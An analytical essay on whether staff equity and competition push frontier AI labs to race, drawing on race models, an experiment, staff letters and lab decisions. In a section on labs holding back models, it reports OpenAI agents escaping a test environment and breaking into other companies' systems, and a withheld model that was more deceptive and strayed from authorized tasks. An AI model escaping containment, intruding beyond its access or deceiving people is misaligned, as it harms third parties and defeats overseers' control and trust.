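In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With only a few, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources may improve safety because firms can invest in both speed and safety. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few competitors. Nobody knows whether there are few enough frontier labs today for this to apply, since the threshold depends on the risk of doom and the size of the prize.

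Competition doesn't reduce every kind of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modeled companies that build products on another company's language model and pay for the model's mistakes themselves, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally made these companies invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's profits. The company that supplied the model could still invest too little, because its customers got much of the benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, while models of AI races deal almost entirely with them, so its results don't conflict with theirs.

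### When rivals can hold each other back

In the two-lab game, each lab chooses once and never sees what the other has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

In the model, each firm can advance its AI at a speed of up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady speed g. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The "effective hazard" is a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where AI and safety knowledge are level. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

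| Effective hazard | In this example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or keeping level with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Keeping level with safety, but not a permanent race |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the hazard at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it raced too. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off if they slowed down together.

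The two-lab game also has a middle range if the first lab to go fast adds most of the risk. Suppose one fast lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20%, and a second raises it only to 25%. If L is 2V, each lab prefers to stay slow as long as the other does, but prefers to go fast once the other has, because doing so then adds only 5 percentage points of risk. To slow down, labs in this situation need to be confident that their rival will too, but they don't need different motives.

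Racing is hardest to stop when the danger is low, because a small risk gives selfish labs little reason to hold back. If each fast lab added one percentage point of risk instead of ten, L would have to exceed 27.7V before the labs slowed down. The public could still want them to slow down, because a 1% chance of catastrophe is terrible for 8 billion people.

Labs usually have internal models that their rivals know little about, so Fudenberg and Koh also studied what happens when a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the middle range of risk, with some limit on how dangerous AI can get, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. At low risk, it fails however short the delay is. A rule that covered only released models would leave this problem in place, since labs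 could keep racing in private.

Whether labs slow down also depends on how much they trust each other to do the same. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. In their model, the firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational firms almost never race forever if it is high.

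Faster detection can backfire when trust between firms is moderate. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Speeding up detection further solves the problem, because the firm that stops first then gives up very little.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The rule would cut capability research from 50% of the labs' computing power to 0.06%.

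Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is simply the rate at which the labs discount future profits. A racing lab needs

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, Nr is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the contest for the prize adds another 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much as under the common rule.

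The contest looks like the main cause of the labs' speed, but Gan did not measure its strength. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of κ that produced this result. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore can't show that the contest makes labs go this fast. It does show that, if they go this fast and the other assumptions hold, impatience and the harm they ignore are too weak to explain their speed. The model attributes the rest to the contest, though some of it could be due to conviction or national rivalry.

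The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan calculated the contest's share of the extra risk twice, removing the contest first in one calculation and second in the other, and averaged the two results. The average is 65% if racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and 44% if it carries a 25% risk.

Halving the strength of the contest at all three labs would lengthen the 18 months to 29 and reduce the risk from 75% to 49%. This is the most relevant result for redesigning pay, because rewards that depended less on beating rivals would weaken the contest for the people who receive them. But investors would still want to win, and the calculation assumes that the contest weakens at every lab.

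### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied risked a setback. The more often they had played Unsafe, the higher the risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

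There was no significant difference in how often people played Safe between the 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people play Safe more often. Many people played Unsafe even when it could lead to a 90% chance of a setback. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, though the researchers had expected it to.

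Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 80% higher. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised their odds of playing Unsafe by about a third.

The evidence that people copied their opponents is stronger than the evidence about falling behind. The effect of falling behind was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. The effect was slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

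The setback in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders. Players therefore had a stronger selfish reason to be careful than AI labs do, and many were still careless. But they were playing a game with a stranger, and nobody's life depended on it.

### From staff pay to a company's decision

All these models treat a lab as one decision-maker, but a real lab has founders, directors, investors and thousands of staff. If a lab took away all its employees' shares, its investors would still want it to win, and it might go just as fast. Showing that staff pay affects a lab's speed therefore requires a separate argument.

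The argument is simplest for founders and top executives, who have large stakes and help set the schedule. It is less obvious for a leader like Sam Altman, who has no shares in OpenAI. But a lab that pays its staff in shares needs to keep its share price up. If it falls behind and the price drops, unvested grants lose value and rivals can hire its researchers more easily. So even a leader with no personal stake has a reason to avoid falling behind, partly because of how the lab pays its staff.

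Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The labs will have to earn a profit on that investment, and Mills says this means outpacing competitors.

Most employees have no say over the schedule, but they can make it harder for leaders to hurry by warning the board, refusing to work on a project or leaving. With the earlier numbers, employees who would gain less than $5.9 million from winning should want their own lab to slow down. A leader who wanted to race would meet more resistance if most of the staff were in that group than if most had $20 million to gain. How much this matters depends on whether leaders listen to staff, so a reviewer could ask the lab for examples of launches that changed because employees objected.

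Despite the large stakes, people inside the labs still argue about whether to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has given talks to current lab employees since leaving OpenAI, told Mills that the companies keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

### Racing from conviction

Some staff may race because they think the world will be safer if their lab wins. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the company's leaders and employees as sincerely altruistic. Zarkesh thinks this is part of the problem, because people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

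Zarkesh cites as an example a commitment, since removed, to pause progress under certain conditions even if no other lab did. According to the letter, Anthropic also has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed. Employees who see themselves as altruists have a similar incentive, because they would find it painful to conclude that their work had done harm. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

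The two-lab game can include this motive. An employee might care only about preventing a catastrophe and gain nothing from winning. If it makes no difference which lab wins, this employee always wants their own lab to go slow, because going fast adds 10 percentage points of risk. But going fast also makes a rival's victory 30 points less likely. If the employee thinks a catastrophe is over 33 points more likely when the rival wins than when their own lab does, they should want their lab to go fast.

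That is a very low opinion of a rival, but it doesn't have to be as low if the employee also stands to gain money. Suppose they would gain $3 million if their lab won and value avoiding a catastrophe at $12 million. They should then want to race if they think a rival's victory adds more than about 16 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If owning shares also biases what they believe about the rival, they may reach 16 points without much evidence. Conviction and money can therefore both push an employee towards racing, so signs of sincerity are not always evidence that pay doesn't matter.

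In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. So8res leaves both questions open but argues that anyone who builds it for this reason must do everything they can to change the situation that forces the choice. That seems a fair test of conviction, since a lab that races only because it distrusts its rivals should work hard to find a way for everyone to slow down.

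Another test is whether the lab would use its lead for safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would accept the dangers of a race for a few weeks of extra safety work.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether conviction or money matters more. Staff support for a law that slows every lab wouldn't show which, because staff who cared only about money would gain from such a law too. A rival becoming more careful should make staff who race from conviction less keen to race, but it gives those who race for money no reason to change their minds. Zarkesh, who had presumably earned a good deal of equity by then, began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world partly because its competitors had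 come to share many of its concerns. One letter can't show how common this is. Researchers could anonymously survey staff about their financial stakes and how dangerous they think a rival's victory would be.

### Rivalry between states

Governments can race too, even though their officials aren't paid in lab shares. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and, as Mills reports, repeated that he would not slow AI down.

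If this rivalry would push the labs forward anyway, changing how their staff are paid will achieve less. But governments may not be trapped as the labs in the two-lab game are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Racing makes the other country more likely to race, and the benefits may be smaller than supporters think. If a country would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too, it could do better by offering a deal it can verify.

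Racing can also help a rival directly. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up Chinese AI through distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. Each time an American lab builds a more capable model, it gives the labs behind it something better to copy. An employee who wants to beat China should count that as a drawback of speed.

### Why pay reform at one lab leaves the race in place

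Suppose one lab moves everyone, including its leaders, to fixed salaries, and they all decide to go slow. The rival's staff still have their shares, and going fast is still their best choice. In the two-lab game, the risk of catastrophe falls from 25% to 15%, half the reduction the two labs could achieve together. The rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%.

Gan's results for three labs are less encouraging. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

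An 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would still be a huge achievement. But the calculation assumes that the lab nearly stops its research, and a change in pay alone is unlikely to make it do so. Investors would object, and some researchers would leave for labs that still offered shares. Staff who thought their rivals were reckless might keep racing even without a financial reason. A pay reform could still improve decisions that don't make the lab fall behind its rivals, such as whether to report a worrying test result. It could also help if other labs copied it.

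### What common limits on pace would change

If a law made both labs in the game go slow, each would expect 0.475V instead of 0.375V, so even selfish staff should support it. This may explain why lab leaders call for regulation while spending billions to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be public-minded restraint, because having the same rules for everyone relieves firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every lab.

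A common limit wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat. A lab that secretly went fast while its rival obeyed would expect 0.68V, a gain of 0.205V. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 0.41V to deter a lab that cared only about the prize. Employees would often be the first to know about cheating, but those with the largest financial stakes would have the most to lose by reporting it, so pay would still affect whether they spoke up.

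On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta. The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, bring in outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

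The accord could still make AI safer. If audits cut every risk in the two-lab game by a fifth, the chance of catastrophe with both labs racing would fall from 25% to 20%. But going fast would then be less dangerous, so L would have to exceed 2.8V instead of 2.05V before either lab slowed down. Gan found a similar effect. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

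The proposals of November 2026 deal with speed more directly. Amodei proposed that labs wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. This would work like a rule that slowed both labs in the game, as long as neither could hide such a model. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and the labs would have billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because labs guard these numbers closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would publish theirs. If labs agreed to cap the measure, they would limit the models themselves instead of the time spent on them. The figures could also help with the problem of hidden capabilities if they covered internal models and someone outside the lab could check them.

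Perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, as Zarkesh acknowledges, because later training and safety filters also affect how much harm a model can do. OpenAI may also prefer the measure because it would favor OpenAI. Every lab will probably prefer the rule that suits it best, and there will be reasonable arguments against every rule. Staff who distrust rival labs and own a lot of stock in their own will find those arguments especially persuasive. One way to avoid this would be to let people with no stake in any lab choose the measure.

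Limits on pace could also serve the companies more than the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Competition law would be another obstacle to a private deal, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The common rule that gives 69 months maximizes what the labs' owners get, and leaves out patients waiting for treatments and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government setting a limit for the public would have to weigh both, and could choose a different speed.

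## What staff with large stakes did when speed and safety conflicted

Most of the evidence on whether equity makes labs hurry comes from models, experiments and other industries. But staff at frontier labs have made choices with their own money at stake, and we can compare those choices with what someone who cared only about the share price would have done. A match is weak evidence that money drove the choice, because loyalty, fear and conviction often lead people to the same one. Choices that went against people's financial interest are more informative, especially if they gave up a lot of money.

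### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

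On Monday, staff sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* first reported more than 500 signatures and then, at 11:45 that morning, more than 650. The South China Morning Post soon reported more than 700, out of about 770 employees, and the total eventually reached 738. Altman was back by Wednesday. OpenAI also completed the share sale, at a valuation of at least $80 billion, the New York Times reported in February 2024.

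Staff had a good financial reason to sign. Without Altman, an employee who had planned to sell $2 million of stock would probably have sold none and been left with shares in a collapsing company. Signing carried very little risk because the signatories had only threatened to leave. Leaving could have been expensive. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but staff doubted that it would replace their equity, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. A former employee called the threat a bluff, according to Wccftech's account of the same report.

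One employee admitted to Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats the remark and adds a motive unrelated to money, that staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. Others felt pressure to sign the letter. That pressure probably grew during the day, since anyone who held out risked being one of a few dozen people who hadn't supported Altman by the time he came back.

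The signatures can't show which motive mattered most. If money mattered most, people with little equity should have signed less often than people with a lot. But only about 32 employees didn't sign, so nearly everyone signed whatever their stake. The order in which they signed might reveal more, especially among people who joined at the same time but received different equity grants.

It is also unclear how many staff thought they were choosing between speed and safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, later testified that he spent about a year collecting evidence of what he considered Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Republic World reports that he told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The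 board explained very little of this at the time, so many signatories may have thought four directors were wrecking their company without giving a reason.

Sutskever's behavior doesn't fit a simple financial explanation. He testified in 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion. If he owned the same fraction in 2023, his stake was worth roughly $700 million at the tender offer price. He nevertheless voted to dismiss Altman while the tender offer was pending. Three days later he signed the letter against his own board and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

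Ilya Sutskever's reversal on Sam Altman's ouster protected his fortune, but he gave another reason for it. He feared that OpenAI would collapse and, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, did not want it "to be destroyed". The decision that saves a founder's company usually also protects the value of his shares, so we can't tell from it which one Sutskever cared about more.

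The letter shows how much power shareholding staff can have when they act together. OpenAI had a nonprofit board so that someone other than its investors and employees would have final authority, and the employees overruled it in less than a week.

### Personal wealth in Musk v. OpenAI

Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI and now owned a competitor. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of enriching themselves by abandoning its nonprofit mission, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The trial made public some information about what OpenAI's leaders owned and had wanted.

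Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in the company, according to Newsday (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly brought up the $30 billion while questioning Brockman, Local News Matters reports. Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

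In September 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about who would control OpenAI, Brockman wrote in notes to himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). In the same notes, he called the dispute the only chance "to get out from Elon" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

Brockman's notes show that he was thinking about getting rich when he helped decide what kind of company OpenAI would become. They also show that he wanted to be free of Musk, and he may have had other reasons he didn't write down. The decision was about ownership, not about whether to spend longer testing a model. But it affected every later decision about whether to test longer, because OpenAI couldn't have paid its staff in equity without a for-profit arm.

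Fortune reported in May 2026 that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. So the court never decided whether his accusation was true.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, acted against his financial interest in the same case. In April 2025, he and eleven other former staff asked the court to consider their arguments against the company's plan to restructure. "I actually stand to lose a lot of money if Elon's lawsuit is successful," he told Fortune (2025), adding that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity. Markov was later on the staff of Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have had something to gain too, though few people would risk much of their savings to give a new employer a small advantage. He no longer worked at OpenAI, so he could object without losing his job there.

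### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), soon had 1,171 signatures, and Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

The critics of equity pay would expect support to be weakest at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff have most of their wealth in AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

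| Employer | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as DeepMind's. The real gap is probably larger, because some of the 199 signatories counted as DeepMind's worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Equity evidently didn't stop hundreds of people at Anthropic from signing four months before the company listed its shares.

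But the companies differ in other ways. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so staff had little reason to fear that signing would annoy their managers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply to reporters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Comparing colleagues at the same lab who own different amounts of stock would be a much better test.

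Many of the signatories were very senior. They included Amodei, four people who listed themselves as co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei's stake was worth about $19.9 billion when Anthropic went public. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers focused on well-known people, so the signing rate among leaders was probably far above the average.

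The seniority of the others is harder to judge. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures, including 62 from Meta. Most people gave no job title or called themselves a "member of technical staff", which can mean almost anything. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, used that title. The list also included recruiters, sales staff and people who train new models, so support went well beyond the safety teams.

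Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, even though two of the employers had publicly backed the statement. Two named signatories, Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, resigned in protest within three months.

The signatories asked for tools to slow AI if necessary, so people could sign without wanting a slowdown now. Some doubted that even this would work. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

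### Why a slowdown for everyone costs shareholders less

The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. An employee loses far less when every lab slows down than when only their own does, which affects what readers can infer from the statement about the signatories' motives.

Suppose two labs each have half of a market and are each worth $1 trillion. If both wait a year, they earn the same profits a year later, which lowers each lab's value by about 9% at a discount rate of 10% a year. If only one waits, it also loses customers. If its market share falls from 50% to 35%, its value falls by about 36%.

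An employee with $6 million of stock would lose about $545,000 if both labs waited and $2.2 million if only their own did. If they value their own life at $12 million, as in the earlier calculations, they should want a joint delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 4.5 percentage points. They should want their lab to wait alone only if that cuts the risk by more than 18 points. A delay at one lab would probably reduce the risk less than a joint delay, because the other lab would keep going.

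Signing a petition costs even less. If the petition raises the chance of a one-year common delay by 10 percentage points, and each of the 1,171 signatories contributes equally, one signature costs this employee $47 on average. Even people who care a lot about money might give up $47 to feel honest.

A real slowdown could cost more than this example suggests. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and frightened investors might sell. But staff at the leading labs could also gain from rules that make it harder for other companies to catch up. Support for a shared slowdown is therefore good evidence that staff take the danger seriously, but it only weakly suggests that they would give up money to reduce it.

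### Campaigns inside the labs

Some staff challenged their employers more directly in February 2026, when more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was asking their own companies to accept what Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so they were siding with a competitor at the possible expense of a government contract. Each of them probably had little money at stake, especially those at Google.

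By the autumn, leading researchers had gained political influence inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers criticized it. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and several publicly agreed with Coxon's warnings while keeping their jobs.

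In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. He said this about ten weeks before the company's listing, when a researcher who cared only about the share price would have kept quiet.

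Large pay packages may have made such criticism easier. Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, which had also pushed some packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and won them favorable vesting terms. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Researchers in such demand risk little by being fired, because a competitor can replace the shares they lose. A junior employee with the same worries is in a much weaker position.

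In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi treats the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent, but she gives no evidence that it fired the three for their opinions.

The campaigns also asked for fairly small concessions. The canceled donation was less than a thousandth of Brockman's stake, and a state law on audits or transparency applies to competitors too. Executives may have changed course partly because the public had turned against AI. Not every lobbyist supported the researchers' position, either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

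*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies in November. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether. Staff who knew the models well feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

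Her article appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when its employees had nearly all their wealth in the company's stock. A permanent ban on releases would hurt that stock far more than a six-week delay. The people who wanted a ban were therefore either ignoring their financial interest or so frightened that it no longer mattered to them. But we can't infer from two dozen sources what share of the staff agreed with them, and expressing a view to colleagues or anonymously to a journalist requires less sacrifice than resigning.

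An employee can oppose a release without opposing speed. Some people at the labs suggested keeping the most powerful models for internal use. The lab would lose sales, but it could still use the models to develop better ones, perhaps faster if it no longer had to prepare them for customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An employee who supported internal use only would lose much less than one who wanted training to stop.

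### When a lab held back its own model

Labs have sometimes slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The company had commercial reasons to pause. It needed to find out how the agents had escaped, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost customers.

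OpenAI made a more deliberate choice in September, when it canceled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

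OpenAI's evaluators did not play down the results and its managers did not ignore them, as they might have if everyone there had cared only about the next month's sales. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that equity keeps risk evaluators quiet, though we hear only about the faults they report.

The cancellation probably didn't cost OpenAI much. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it still had a new model to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Businesses also don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that was excellent for customers but carried a small risk of catastrophe would be a better test.

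Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run is closer to such a test, because the company had found no fault in a product that was ready to sell. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the company seems to have made at least part of the decision before the listing, when looking slow was expensive. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter was disappointing, and attributed it partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' models.

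Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the delay. Better security makes it harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal its models, which are its most valuable property. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before it announced the delay. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford to wait, and it needed more computing power than it had committed to buy. Computers that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers.

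The delay may also achieve little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors haven't stopped training.

Two extra days could still be valuable, and the security and alignment work may matter more. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic, it also barely hurts shareholders, which might help explain why the share price didn't fall. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will make modest sacrifices for safety, but neither has yet had to choose between a long delay and keeping its place among the leading labs.

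### Staff who kept their shares

In Anthropic's 2026 tender offer, employees could sell shares for cash or keep them, knowing their value might rise or fall. Some kept shares they could have sold. This left them with more to lose from a delay, and a critic might conclude that they were betting on a race.

People keep shares for many reasons, though. They may expect the price to rise, want to put off a tax bill or not need the money. Effective altruists may be waiting to give away a larger sum. Someone worried about Anthropic's direction might also keep shares for the voting rights. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's registration statement that its founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of its board.

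Keeping shares doesn't show that an employee thinks AI is safe. If AI killed everyone, cash would be as useless as stock, so the risk of extinction is a reason to sell only for people who would spend the money first. The risk of an accident that ruined Anthropic but left the economy working is a stronger reason to sell, because those who had sold would keep their cash. Staff who kept most of their wealth in the company probably didn't think such an accident was likely, or hadn't thought about it much.

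Selling is just as hard to interpret. People may sell because they have lost confidence in the company, because they want to buy a house, or so that they can afford to criticize their employer. If people who have sold are more critical, selling may have freed them to speak, or critics may have been more eager to sell.

### Comparing staff before and after they sell

A lab could separate these explanations if chance decided who was allowed to sell. When staff want to sell more stock in a tender offer than investors want to buy, the company could choose the sellers by lottery. The winners and losers would be similar people with similar opinions, so any later difference in their views on safety would probably be due to the sale. Without a lottery, researchers could compare staff who just meet the minimum holding period for selling shares with colleagues who miss it by a few weeks, since the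 two groups are usually much alike.

An outside organization that staff trust could anonymously survey those who can sell and those who can't, before and after the sale. Suppose 30% of those who can't sell would support a six-week delay at their own lab, compared with 40% of those who can. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For a difference of 5 percentage points, they would need almost 1,400 in each group. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough for either study if enough employees take part.

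The end of Anthropic's lock-up will be less useful to researchers because nearly everyone can sell at once. Researchers would need to know who sold and how much, and to compare the sellers with colleagues who had similar stakes and views beforehand.

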